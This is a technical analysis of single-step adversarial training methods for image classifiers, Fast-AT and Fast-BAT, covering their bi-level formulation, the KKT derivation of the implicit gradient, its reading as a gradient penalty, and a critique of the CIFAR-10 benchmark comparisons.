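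Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step attacks on three CIFAR-10 architectures at ε = 8/255. The perturbations were almost as long as the box allows against PGD-trained networks, and shorter against ordinary ones. So for a network that is already robust, extra Frank-Wolfe steps change few signs, and the first step gives most of the final perturbation. This doesn't prove that the corner is the worst point in the box, since all the gradients come from a single path. The results also cover only finished networks, while single-step training needs extra steps to change few signs throughout training.

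### A quadratic term gives Fast-AT's step

Fast-AT starts from a random point and moves a limited distance, so its lower-level problem needs a penalty for leaving z. Zhang and colleagues use a linear term in sign(g) and a quadratic penalty with weight λ. When the attacker's objective is the negative of the training loss, their lower-level problem is

$$\delta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \Big[-(\delta-z)^{\top}\mathrm{sign}(g)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|_2^2\Big].$$

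Completing the square solves it. Write s for sign(g) and v for δ − z. Then

$$-v^{\top}s+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v\|_2^2=\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big\|v-\frac{1}{\lambda}s\Big\|_2^2-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|s\|_2^2.$$

The last term does not contain δ, so the attacker can ignore it. What remains is λ/2 times the squared distance between δ and the point z + s/λ. The best δ is therefore the point of C closest to z + s/λ, which one finds by clipping each coordinate to its interval:

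$$\delta^*(\theta)=\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\Big(z+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\Big).$$

This is Fast-AT's attack step when z is the random start δ₀ and λ = 1/α. The quadratic term makes the solution unique, and its weight sets the step size. Fast-AT's usual α of 10/255 corresponds to λ = 25.5.

A step of 2ε or more moves every pixel value with a nonzero slope to the edge of its interval, wherever it started. The penalty then doesn't affect the solution, and the random start only determines where the algorithm computes g. Both of Wong and colleagues' collapsed runs trained only on corners, one because its step was 2ε and the other because it started at zero with a step of ε. Two runs are too few to explain the collapse, but they fit the idea that intermediate perturbations matter.

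In the problem that Zhang and colleagues call linearised, the linear term has slope 1 or −1 in coordinate i, matching the sign of gᵢ, whereas the Taylor expansion of the loss has slope gᵢ. The signed term therefore gives a pixel value that barely affects the loss the same weight as one that affects it strongly.

The same step can be derived from the true expansion by replacing the quadratic penalty with a hard limit. Suppose the attacker maximises $g^{\top}(\delta-z)$ over the points of C that differ from z by at most α in any coordinate. Each coordinate moves in the direction of its slope until it has moved by α or reached the edge of C, which gives the clipped signed step. Fast-AT's attack is therefore exactly optimal for a loss that is linear within distance α of z. Because two different problems lead to the same step, the algorithm does not determine a unique lower-level problem.

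### Keeping the magnitudes

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Fast-BAT, uses the true gradient and keeps the quadratic penalty. Completing the square works as before, with g in place of its sign:

$$\delta^*(\theta)=\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\Big(z+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,g\Big).$$

An example with three pixel values shows how the solutions differ. Let g = (0.9, −0.2, 0.001), z = (0.01, 0.02, −0.01) and ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, with no limits on valid pixel values. All three attacks use the same g, although FGSM would normally compute its gradient at zero. Fast-AT takes a step of 1.25ε ≈ 0.039. The unsigned step uses 1/λ = 5000/255 ≈ 19.6, as Zhang and colleagues do at this ε. The last column shows how much the loss rises from its value at z under the linear model.

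| Attack | Slope 0.9 | Slope −0.2 | Slope 0.001 | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start z | 0.010 | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0 |
| FGSM | 0.031 | −0.031 | 0.031 | 0.0296 |
| Fast-AT | 0.031 | −0.019 | 0.029 | 0.0271 |
| Unsigned clipped step | 0.031 | −0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0295 |

Fast-AT moves the second and third values by the same 0.039, although the slope is 200 times as steep for the second. The second value started on the wrong side of zero and does not reach the end of its range that would raise the loss most, so Fast-AT misses about 8% of the possible rise. The unsigned step moves the two values with large slopes to the edge of the allowed range and the third only partway. This loses almost none of the possible rise, because the third value hardly affects the loss.

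A step size of 19.6 is 625 times ε, and clipping removes most of the step. Any pixel value with an absolute slope of at least 0.0032 ends at the edge of its interval, wherever it started. The magnitude of a slope affects δ only below this threshold, so a large 1/λ brings the unsigned perturbation close to an FGSM corner.

The unsigned step also scales with the loss, so doubling the loss doubles the step before clipping but leaves the signed step unchanged. On images where the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes, the unsigned attack therefore barely moves from z, while the signed attack still takes a full step.

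### Why Fast-AT needs no implicit gradient

A bi-level algorithm should also account for how δ\* changes with the weights. In Fast-AT's solution, the weights enter only through sign(g), because z is a random draw that doesn't depend on θ. If no entry of g is zero and g varies continuously with θ, a small enough change in θ flips no signs, so δ\* stays the same and the implicit gradient is zero. The second term of the defender's gradient then vanishes, leaving $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)$ with δ\* held fixed, which is the gradient Fast-AT uses to update the weights.

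Zhang and colleagues obtain this result by assuming that the chain rule applies to both the sign and the clipping operation. That assumption is unnecessary away from sign changes, because the point being clipped does not move, so clipping need not be differentiable at that point. ReLU networks have one more exception, because a slope can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero when an activation switches on or off.

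*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* noted in 2014 that training on FGSM examples therefore gives the model no way to anticipate how the adversary will react when the weights change. The paper also tested differentiable attacks, including one that added the scaled gradient, so that training could take this reaction into account. These attacks regularised the network much less well, perhaps because they were easier to resist. Fast-BAT later used the same idea with clipping and a better-developed method for the derivative.

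### What the zero derivative misses

The attack can change even though its derivative is zero almost everywhere. In the three-pixel example, a small weight update could turn the third slope from 0.001 to −0.001. Fast-AT's perturbation of the third pixel would then jump from 0.029 to −0.031, nearly the full width of the interval. The unsigned step would also change a lot, from 0.010 to −0.030, but it would do so continuously, so its derivative reflects the change.

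For a loss that is linear in δ, the jump does no harm. It happens where the slope is zero, and there the loss is the same at both ends. For a curved loss the two ends can differ. Take one perturbation δ between −1 and 1, one weight θ, and the loss

$$\ell(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta+\delta^3.$$

At z = 0 the slope in δ is θ, so a signed step of size 1 returns δ = 1 when θ is positive and δ = −1 when θ is negative. The loss under this attack is 1.1 at θ = 0.1 and −0.9 at θ = −0.1. But at θ = −0.1, δ = 1 would still give a loss of 0.9, so the change in the weight has reversed the attack's direction and hardly reduced the worst-case loss.

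With δ held fixed, the gradient with respect to the weight θ is δ. Descent therefore lowers θ when θ is positive and raises it when θ is negative, so θ hovers around zero, where the worst-case loss is about 1. The min-max solution is θ = −0.75, where the worst-case loss is only 0.25. The weakness in this example lies in the single-step problem itself. Even a perfect solver for that problem would do no better than descent, because the loss under the attack is lowest, close to −1, just below θ = 0.

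### What the interpretation establishes

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call Fast-AT "equivalent" to a stochastic gradient algorithm for the linearised problem, and their conference slides present the reduction as a theorem. In the body of the paper, however, they describe Fast-AT as an approximate solver and concede that, after the approximations, the updates may no longer reduce the upper-level objective enough. They also consider strong guarantees unlikely for any such algorithm while the sign remains in the lower level.

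The interpretation supplies a definite lower-level problem, which Fast-AT's attack step solves exactly, and an upper-level gradient that agrees with Fast-AT's update wherever no sign is about to change. But it is easy to find a problem that a given attack step solves. Completing the square turned Fast-AT's lower level into finding the point of C closest to z + α·sign(g), and any other target could be used instead. An attack that steps in the opposite direction and lowers the loss solves the problem with target z − α·sign(g), and training on it would have the same bi-level form. Robustness has to come from a link between the linearised problem and the true maximum, which the derivation of the step does not provide.

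### The "pseudo-bilevel" objection

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, dispute that the formulation is bi-level. In a bi-level problem, the upper-level variable alone determines the lower-level objective. Here the objective depends on z as well as the weights θ. Two draws of z at the same θ give two problems with different solutions, so δ\*(θ) is not a function of θ. They call the formulation "pseudo-bilevel" and direct the objection at the unsigned version behind Fast-BAT. They add that it was designed to reproduce the iterates of Fast-AT, whereas their own formulation starts from the classification error.

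The natural reply is to average over z as well:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[\ell(\theta,\delta^*(\theta;z))\big].$$

For each image and each z, the weights now determine the lower-level problem completely. The image and label were already fixed in this way. Robey and colleagues note that the best perturbation in their formulation is a function of the random pair (X, Y), though they omit the dependence for simplicity. The optimisation literature also has precedents. *Necessary Optimality Conditions for Integrated Learning and Optimization Problem in Contextual Optimization* (2026) analyses a problem in which the lower level chooses a decision separately for each random context and the upper level takes an expectation over contexts.

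So the objection holds against the equations as Zhang and colleagues wrote them, which average over only images and labels, but adding z to the expectation removes it. The remaining question is about terminology. *A Single-Timescale Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2021) notes that bi-level problems with a closed-form lower level can reduce to compositional problems, where one function is nested inside another. Fast-AT's lower level has a closed form, so substituting it gives a single minimisation over θ.

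For the signed step, however, the average of Fast-AT's gradients can differ from the derivative of the average loss. For a fixed z, only exceptional weights lie at a jump. But when z varies continuously, there can be starting points close to a jump at every θ, and a small change in the weights flips the attack for some of them. Fast-AT's gradients omit the effect of these flips on the average loss.

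The cubic example shows the difference. Let z be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the step size be 2, so that every attack ends at 1 or −1. The slope at z is θ + 3z². At θ = −0.75 it is negative for the half of the draws with |z| below 0.5, so the attack returns 1 and −1 equally often. The average of the fixed-δ gradients is therefore zero, and on average training would stop there. But the averaged objective has a slope of 1/6 in θ at that point, because lowering θ slightly makes more starting points lead to δ = −1, where the loss is lower.

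The averaged objective has its minimum near θ = −0.87, where the worst-case loss is 0.31. The biased updates instead stop at the min-max solution, where the worst-case loss is 0.25, so the algorithm settles at a more robust point than the minimum it is supposed to find. That is a coincidence of this cubic, and with another loss the bias could just as easily make the result less robust.

Averaging works better for the unsigned step, which Robey and colleagues criticise. That step varies continuously with g, so under suitable smoothness conditions the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average. ReLU networks may not meet those conditions, because g itself can jump.

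Zhang and colleagues take Fast-BAT's default z from a preliminary unsigned gradient step rather than drawing it uniformly at random, which led to catastrophic overfitting at ε = 16/255. If that step starts from a fixed point, the weights and the image determine z, and the objection no longer applies. But z then changes with the weights, so the implicit gradient should also include the derivative of z with respect to them.

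## Fast-BAT: differentiating through the attack step

Zhang and colleagues built Fast-BAT on the unsigned version of the linearised problem. Its solution changes continuously with the weights, so the weight update can account for that change. Fast-BAT therefore differs from Fast-AT both in how it attacks an image and in how it updates the weights.

### One training iteration

Assume for now that the attacker minimises −ℓ. For each image, Fast-BAT does the following:

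1. Take one step along the unsigned gradient of the loss and clip the result to C. This warm-up gives the linearisation point z.
2. Compute the gradient at z and take a second unsigned, clipped step: $\delta^*=\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\big(z+\tfrac1\lambda\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,z)\big)$.
3. Record which entries of δ\* lie strictly inside their intervals. Let M be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of these entries and a 0 for each clipped one.
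4. Update the weights with a direct term and an implicit-gradient term:

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\alpha_1\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)-\frac{\alpha_2}{\lambda}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)\,M\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\,\ell$ has one row per weight and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel value changes with that weight. To avoid storing the matrix, an implementation can compute the masked input gradient $v=M\nabla_\delta\,\ell$, treat $v$ as a constant, form the scalar $v^{\top}\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)$ and backpropagate from it to the weights. Backpropagating through a gradient and taking the extra attack step make an epoch about 2.7 times as long as Fast-AT's.

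The two rates α₁ and α₂ let the user weight the terms separately. Zhang and colleagues use a cyclic schedule for α₁, which rises from 0 to 0.2 over ten epochs and returns to 0 over the next ten. They set α₂ so that α₂/λ = 0.1α₁. On CIFAR-10 they use λ = 255/5000 at ε = 8/255 and λ = 255/2500 at ε = 16/255.

They also tried three other ways to choose z: a uniformly random point, a random corner of the ε-box, and a signed step of length 0.5ε. The unsigned warm-up gave the best robust accuracy at ε = 16/255, which they find unsurprising because the warm-up matches the Taylor expansion used in the attack.

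### Deriving the implicit gradient

The implicit gradient is the derivative of δ\* with respect to θ. Zhang and colleagues compute it by differentiating the conditions that δ\* satisfies as the solution of the attacker's problem. They explain that they avoid applying the chain rule to the clipped step because clipping is not differentiable everywhere.

Each coordinate of δ has to stay between a lower end $p_i=\max(-\varepsilon,-x_i)$ and an upper end $q_i=\min(\varepsilon,1-x_i)$. The whole box is therefore a list of linear inequalities:

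$$B\delta\le b,\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}I\\-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}q\\-p\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image the list has 6,144 entries, two for each colour value.

At an unconstrained minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero. At a constrained minimum it can be nonzero, provided that every direction in which the objective would fall leads out of the allowed set. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this with a multiplier $\mu_j\ge 0$ for each inequality, which measures how strongly that inequality holds the solution back. Write g for $\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,z)$. The attacker minimises $-(\delta-z)^{\top}g+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|_2^2$ over the box, and the conditions are

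$$-g+\lambda(\delta^*-z)+B^{\top}\mu=0,\qquad B\delta^*\le b,\qquad \mu\ge 0,\qquad \mu_j\,(B\delta^*-b)_j=0\ \text{ for every } j.$$

The condition on the products allows a multiplier to be positive only where its inequality holds with equality. Because the objective is convex and the constraints are linear, a point satisfies all four conditions if and only if it is the minimum.

The conditions give the clipped step in each coordinate. If $\delta_i^*$ lies strictly inside its interval, both multipliers are zero and $\delta_i^*=z_i+g_i/\lambda$. If $\delta_i^*=q_i$, the multiplier for the upper end is $g_i-\lambda(q_i-z_i)$. This is nonnegative exactly when $z_i+g_i/\lambda\ge q_i$, which means the unclipped step reaches or passes the upper end.

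Now let the weights change slightly. A positive multiplier stays positive, and a coordinate strictly inside its interval stays inside. The same inequalities therefore remain active, meaning that they hold with equality. Let B₀ contain the active rows of B, and let μ₀ contain their multipliers. If g changes by dg while z stays fixed, the other quantities have to change so that

$$\lambda\,d\delta^*+B_0^{\top}d\mu_0=dg,\qquad B_0\,d\delta^*=0.$$

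Each row of B₀ has a single entry of 1 or −1, and no two rows refer to the same coordinate, so $B_0B_0^{\top}=I$. Multiplying the first equation by B₀ removes dδ\* and leaves dμ₀ = B₀dg. Substituting this back gives

$$d\delta^*=\frac1\lambda\big(I-B_0^{\top}B_0\big)\,dg=\frac1\lambda\,M\,dg.$$

The matrix $B_0^{\top}B_0$ is diagonal, with a 1 for every clipped coordinate. Subtracting it from the identity leaves the mask M from step 3.

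In the earlier example with three pixel values, the unsigned step clipped the first value at its upper end and the second at its lower end, so B₀ has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and M has the diagonal (0, 0, 1). If a weight update raises the third slope by 0.0001, the third perturbation rises by 19.6 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.002. Changes of this size in the other two slopes have no effect on δ\*, because those steps overshoot the box by a wide margin.

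### What the KKT route adds to the chain rule

The derivation gives the same mask as automatic differentiation. The clipping function has slope 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it, so the chain rule leaves the derivative of the unclipped step unchanged for unclipped coordinates and sets it to zero for clipped ones.

Both routes also fail when $z_i+g_i/\lambda$ equals $q_i$ exactly, where the inequality is active but its multiplier is zero. A small increase in the slope then leaves $\delta_i^*$ at the edge, while a small decrease moves it inside, so no single derivative exists. Zhang and colleagues write that the chain rule "does not yield a rigorous derivation" because the projection is not smooth everywhere. That objection applies at these points, but their own proof assumes a fixed set of active constraints, so it does not cover them either. The KKT conditions are more useful for constraints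 that link several coordinates, such as a limit on the sum of all changes, because one can't clip each coordinate separately.

Two later papers work around the missing derivative. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that the constrained attacker's solution may not be differentiable in the weights. It moves the constraint into the attack objective as a penalty, so that the derivative exists if the loss is twice differentiable and a certain matrix is invertible. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) keeps the linear constraints and smooths the problem with random perturbations, which makes the upper-level objective differentiable with probability one. Its convergence proof makes no direct assumption about how the lower-level solution varies. In Fast-BAT, exact ties between a step and an edge should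 be rare, so the practical effect of the kinks is probably small compared with that of the approximations discussed below.

### The extra term is a gradient penalty

When the attacker minimises −ℓ, the implicit-gradient term has a simple interpretation. Consider the function

$$r(\theta)=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\big\|M\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)\big\|_2^2,$$

and differentiate it with respect to the weights while δ\* and M stay fixed. Since M² = M, the result is $\tfrac1\lambda\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\,\ell\,M\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell$, which is exactly the vector that Fast-BAT multiplies by α₂. With α₂/λ = 0.1α₁, the complete update is therefore one gradient step of size α₁ on

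$$\ell(\theta,\delta^*)+0.05\,\big\|M\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)\big\|_2^2.$$

So Fast-BAT lowers the loss on the attacked image and penalises the steepness of the loss at that image, counting only the pixel values that clipping left free. The function it minimises changes between iterations because each iteration computes a new δ\* and a new mask. This also happens in ordinary adversarial training, which likewise holds δ fixed during each weight update. If the attack objective is not −ℓ, the term Fast-BAT adds to the gradient multiplies the derivatives of two different functions and is no longer the gradient of a squared norm.

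The abstract of Zhang and colleagues describes the method as working without "explicit robust regularization". This is true in that they never write a penalty into the objective, but obtain the term by differentiating through the attack. However, a programmer who added 0.05 times the masked squared norm to the loss, and stopped gradients from flowing through δ\* and M, would get the same weight update. The lack of an explicit regulariser reflects only how they derived the algorithm, and gives no reason to expect Fast-BAT to behave differently from a method with an explicit gradient penalty.

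Zhang and colleagues also suggest that penalising the norm of the input gradient directly may not give state-of-the-art robustness. They infer this from observing that Fast-BAT and a gradient-alignment method both have flatter loss surfaces than Fast-AT. That observation does not support the inference, and none of their baselines penalises the norm directly. Fast-BAT's own extra term is a direct penalty on the input-gradient norm, restricted by the mask.

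If the attack found an exact maximiser of ℓ, the penalty would be zero, because every unclipped slope is zero at a smooth maximum. The penalty therefore measures how far the attack stopped short of a stationary point on the unclipped pixels, and training can reduce it by making the loss flatter at δ\* even if the worst point in the box is elsewhere. Four of the 2022 paper's six authors later took a different view of the min-max case. In *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023) say that the implicit term can be neglected in min-max problems. Their argument covers only an unconstrained attacker, but the earlier argument from Danskin's theorem showed that the conclusion also holds for the box.

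### The direct term already contains the same penalty

The direct term is also sensitive to steepness, because the algorithm evaluates it at an attacked image. To first order in the size of the second step,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)\approx\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,z)+\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\,\ell(\theta,z)\,(\delta^*-z).$$

For an unclipped pixel value, the second step is gᵢ/λ. Its contribution to the last product is the weight gradient of gᵢ²/(2λ), a squared-slope penalty with coefficient 1/(2λ). This coefficient is about 9.8 at ε = 8/255, and the implicit-gradient term adds only 0.05 to it if the slopes at z and δ\* are similar. For a clipped pixel value, the direct term instead penalises roughly the absolute slope times the distance from z to the edge, as FGSM training does.

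So where the loss is close to linear, removing the implicit-gradient term would weaken the penalty on unclipped pixels by about half a per cent. Most of the difference between Fast-BAT and Fast-AT there would have to come from the unsigned attack and its warm-up step.

The comparison can change when the loss curves strongly between z and δ\*. The slopes at δ\* may then be much larger than those at z, and the implicit-gradient term grows with the slopes at δ\*. This may explain why a suitable α₂ helps against catastrophic overfitting, as Zhang and colleagues report, but testing it would require training with α₂ = 0 and everything else unchanged.

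### Which pixels remain unclipped

The mask depends on the size of the slopes. A pixel value that starts the second step at zero moves by gᵢ/λ, so clipping stops it when

$$|g_i|\ \ge\ \lambda\varepsilon.$$

This threshold is (255/5000)(8/255) = 0.0016 at ε = 8/255. At ε = 16/255, both λ and ε are twice as large, so the threshold is 0.0064. The threshold is lower for pixel values close to black or white, which have less room to move. A value of 3 on the 0-to-255 scale can fall by only three steps, so at the smaller ε a slope of −0.0006 is enough to push it to 0.

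The warm-up step makes clipping more likely. If it also starts at zero with step size 1/λ, and the slope is the same at both points, the two steps together move the pixel value by 2gᵢ/λ. The pixel value then reaches the edge when the slope is half the threshold, or 0.0008 in the first case.

The network's confidence also matters, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. Suppose that, in a two-class network, the difference between the class scores changes at a rate of 0.1 with respect to one pixel value. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the slope of the loss has magnitude 0.01 and the pixel value is clipped. At a probability of 0.99, the magnitude is 0.001 and a pixel value that starts at zero stays within the clipping limits. The implicit-gradient term is therefore active on more pixels in images that the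 network classifies confidently.

These thresholds also limit the size of the penalty. If all 3,072 values start at zero and stay unclipped at ε = 8/255, and the slopes at δ\* equal those at z, the squared norm is less than 3,072 × 0.0016² ≈ 0.008. Multiplying by 0.05 gives a penalty of less than 0.0004. For comparison, the cross-entropy of a uniform guess among ten classes is 2.3. The penalty can exceed 0.0004 if the slopes grow between z and δ\*.

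All of this assumes that g is the gradient of a single image's loss. Zhang and colleagues write their main equations that way, but their convergence appendix defines the attack objective as an average over the batch. Common deep-learning libraries also average the cross-entropy by default. Zhang and colleagues use batches of 128, so averaging divides each image's input gradient by 128 and raises the thresholds on the image's own slopes to about 0.2 at ε = 8/255 and 0.8 at ε = 16/255.

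Averaging the loss changes the attack substantially. For a slope of 0.01 at ε = 8/255, the second step would be about six times ε without averaging, and clipping would remove most of it. With averaging, the step would be about 5% of ε. If the implicit-gradient term uses the averaged loss throughout, its coefficient on each image's squared norm also falls from 0.05 to about 0.0004, though its ratio to the matching part of the direct term stays the same. Fast-AT is unaffected because dividing a gradient by 128 does not change its sign. Anyone reimplementing Fast-BAT needs to know which convention the published values of λ assume before using them.

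Experiments with different values of λ give some indication that clipping does not dominate completely. At ε = 16/255, robust accuracy against PGD rose from 19.02% to 27.69% as 1/λ increased from 500/255 to 2500/255. Zhang and colleagues changed α₂ along with λ, which kept the penalty's coefficient at 0.05. If nearly every pixel value had been clipped at all these settings, the attack would hardly have changed, making such a large effect hard to explain.

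### How far the update is from the bi-level gradient

The exact gradient of the linearised bi-level objective weights the direct and implicit terms equally, which requires α₂ = α₁. The rule α₂/λ = 0.1α₁ instead gives α₂ ≈ 0.005α₁ at ε = 8/255 and 0.01α₁ at ε = 16/255. Restoring the full weight at ε = 8/255 would raise the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 9.8. Zhang and colleagues say the separate rate helps control errors in the estimated second-order term. This is a reasonable aim, since the estimate multiplies two noisy derivatives from the same small batch. But with 99.5% of the implicit term missing at ε = 8/255, the update does not even roughly approximate the bi-level gradient where that term is important. For example, if the direct term were 1 and the implicit term −2, the full derivative would be −1 and the Fast-BAT update would move the weight in the wrong direction.

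Their test of different α₂ values does not settle how much the term contributes. They varied α₂ from 0.025α₁ down to 0.008α₁ at ε = 16/255, without trying zero. Three of the four robust accuracies, 21.42%, 23.34% and 27.69%, also appear in the test of λ, so the two tables seem to share runs in which both quantities changed. The best entry is listed at α₂ = 0.0125α₁, although the stated rule would give 0.0102α₁ for the λ they use at this ε.

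Fast-BAT can also lose a large part of the implicit gradient because it treats the warm-up point z as a constant. In the simplest case, the loss is linear in δ and neither step reaches an edge. A warm-up from zero with the same step size then gives δ\* = 2g/λ, whose derivative with respect to g is 2/λ, but the formula with fixed z gives only half of that. When the loss is curved, a change in z also changes the gradient used in the second step, and Fast-BAT omits the resulting term.

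Another mismatch is that the published formula evaluates the mixed derivative at δ\*. The KKT derivation requires $\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\,\ell(\theta,z)$, because the linearised attack depends on the weights through the gradient at z. For the one-pixel loss ℓ = ½θδ², with z = 0.1, λ = 1 and a box wide enough to avoid clipping, the attack returns δ\* = 0.1 + 0.1θ, whose derivative in θ is 0.1. At θ = 1, the mixed derivative at δ\* is 0.2, twice the correct value. Using δ\* is convenient because both factors of the extra term then come from the same point, which makes the term exactly the gradient of a squared norm. If the mixed derivative were taken at z, the term would be the gradient of an inner product between the slopes at z and the slopes at δ\*, with the latter held constant.

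### The Hessian-free assumption

Most of Zhang and colleagues' discussion of approximations concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the attack objective with respect to δ. Their general formula for the implicit gradient contains the inverse of this matrix. They write the Hessian as $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}\,\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}+\lambda I$ and then assume that the first term is zero.

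The linearised problem does not need this assumption. Its objective is a linear function of δ plus the quadratic $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|_2^2$, so its Hessian is exactly λI for any network. The curvature of the real loss would matter only if the attacker minimised $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,\delta)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|_2^2$ without linearising first, and a single clipped step would not generally solve that problem.

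The justification is also incomplete for the original loss. A ReLU network's class scores are piecewise linear in the input, but cross-entropy is a curved function of those scores. In a two-class network with score-difference gradient w and probability p for the correct class, the loss has curvature p(1 − p)‖w‖₂² in the direction of w. At p = 0.5 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, this is 0.25, about five times the λ used at ε = 8/255. The attacker minimises the negative of the loss, so the quadratic term would be too weak to make the unlinearised problem convex.

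The experimental check compared Fast-BAT with a version that includes the Hessian of the real loss in the implicit gradient. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 49.13% with the Hessian and 48.83% without it. At ε = 16/255, it was 27.82% with and 27.69% without. For networks with the smooth activations Softplus and Swish, the difference was at most 0.2 percentage points. Including the Hessian increased the time per epoch from 61.4 to 82.6 seconds, so leaving it out is sensible in practice. But the Hessian affects only the implicit-gradient term, which the algorithm scales down to about 0.5% or 1% of its full weight. With that scaling, one would expect a small difference in accuracy even if the real curvature were large.

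## What the Fast-BAT experiments show

Zhang and colleagues presented their results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. They trained on CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images of the same size; and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The main network was PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. They trained every method in the table below for 20 epochs with a cyclic learning rate and averaged the results over ten runs with different seeds.

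Each run in the Fast-BAT experiments held out a tenth of the training images and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on them. This form of early stopping favours methods that collapse, because if a network loses its robustness in epoch 15, the results table can still report its accuracy from epoch 14.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with training and testing at the same ε. Fast-AT-GA is Fast-AT with a penalty that keeps the input gradients at nearby points aligned.

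| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | PGD-50-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD-50-10, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39% | 45.49% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 21.83% | 12.49% | 7.7 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.71% | 47.27% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 26.01% | 17.97% | 25.1 |
| 2-step PGD | 81.97% | 44.62% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 24.30% | 15.40% | not reported |
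| 7-step PGD | 81.43% | 50.63% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 31.11% | 22.99% | 121.5 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 48.83% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 27.69% | 18.79% | 20.5 |

At ε = 16/255, Fast-BAT and 2-step PGD have almost the same clean accuracy, but Fast-BAT scores 3.4 points higher under both attacks. At ε = 8/255, Fast-BAT scores 3.5 points higher than 2-step PGD under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 2 points lower. Training with 7-step PGD is the most robust at both values of ε. At ε = 16/255, it scores 4.2 points higher than Fast-BAT under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 6.6 points lower.

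Fast-BAT also beat both Fast-AT and Fast-AT-GA on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, by at least 1.5 points under PGD at both values of ε. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, the only baseline was Fast-AT. Fast-BAT scored 44.64% under PGD and Fast-AT scored 43.43%, but Fast-BAT's clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower.

The results depend more on network architecture. On the wider WideResNet-16-8 at ε = 16/255, Fast-BAT gained 2 points of PGD accuracy over 2-step PGD but lost 4 points of clean accuracy, so the even trade between the two on the smaller network does not hold for every architecture.

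### What counts as a fair comparison

Fast-AT computes one gradient to attack an image, while Fast-BAT computes two, one for the warm-up and one for the main step. A gain over Fast-AT could therefore come from the second attack gradient rather than from the bi-level formulation. Training with 2-step PGD also uses two attack gradients, so it is a better control than Fast-AT.

The 2-step PGD baseline still does not control for total time. Fast-BAT took 61.4 seconds per epoch and Fast-AT took 23.1. Zhang and colleagues give no time for 2-step PGD, but it needs three gradients per weight update where Fast-AT needs two, so an epoch should take about 35 seconds. About four PGD steps would fit in Fast-BAT's 61.4 seconds. A 4-step baseline would show whether differentiating through the attack is a better use of the time than taking more attack steps, but the paper does not include one.

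The 2-step baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. It starts at a random point and takes steps of length 0.5ε. If the slope keeps its sign, the two steps move a pixel value by ε in total, which is enough to reach the edge of the box from half of all starting points. Fast-AT's single step of 1.25ε is enough from five-eighths of them. This may be why the extra step brought no benefit at ε = 8/255, where 2-step PGD scored slightly below Fast-AT under both attacks. All the baselines used the settings recommended in their public code, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose Fast-BAT's settings after trying several.

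The appendix to the Fast-BAT paper includes a baseline that comes closer to Fast-BAT at ε = 8/255. Backward smoothing, a fast method from 2020, took 20.2 minutes and reached 44.55% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.31% clean accuracy. Fast-BAT leads it by 0.6 points under AutoAttack and 0.7 points in clean accuracy. At ε = 16/255 the lead under AutoAttack grows to 3.3 points, so the case for Fast-BAT is much stronger at the larger perturbation size.

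Fast-BAT took 20.5 minutes and 7-step PGD took 121.5, but this sixfold difference may overstate Fast-BAT's advantage. The extra gradients should make 7-step PGD only about four times as slow as Fast-AT, and here it was almost 16 times as slow. At four times, it would have taken about 31 minutes, and Fast-BAT would be only 1.5 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why 7-step PGD was so slow. They ran each baseline in its original setting, so slower code or full-precision arithmetic may be the reason.

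### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

Fast-BAT's accuracy at ε = 16/255 falls from 27.69% under PGD-50-10 to 18.79% under AutoAttack. For about 890 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, almost a third of those that withstood PGD, AutoAttack found a successful perturbation that PGD missed with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

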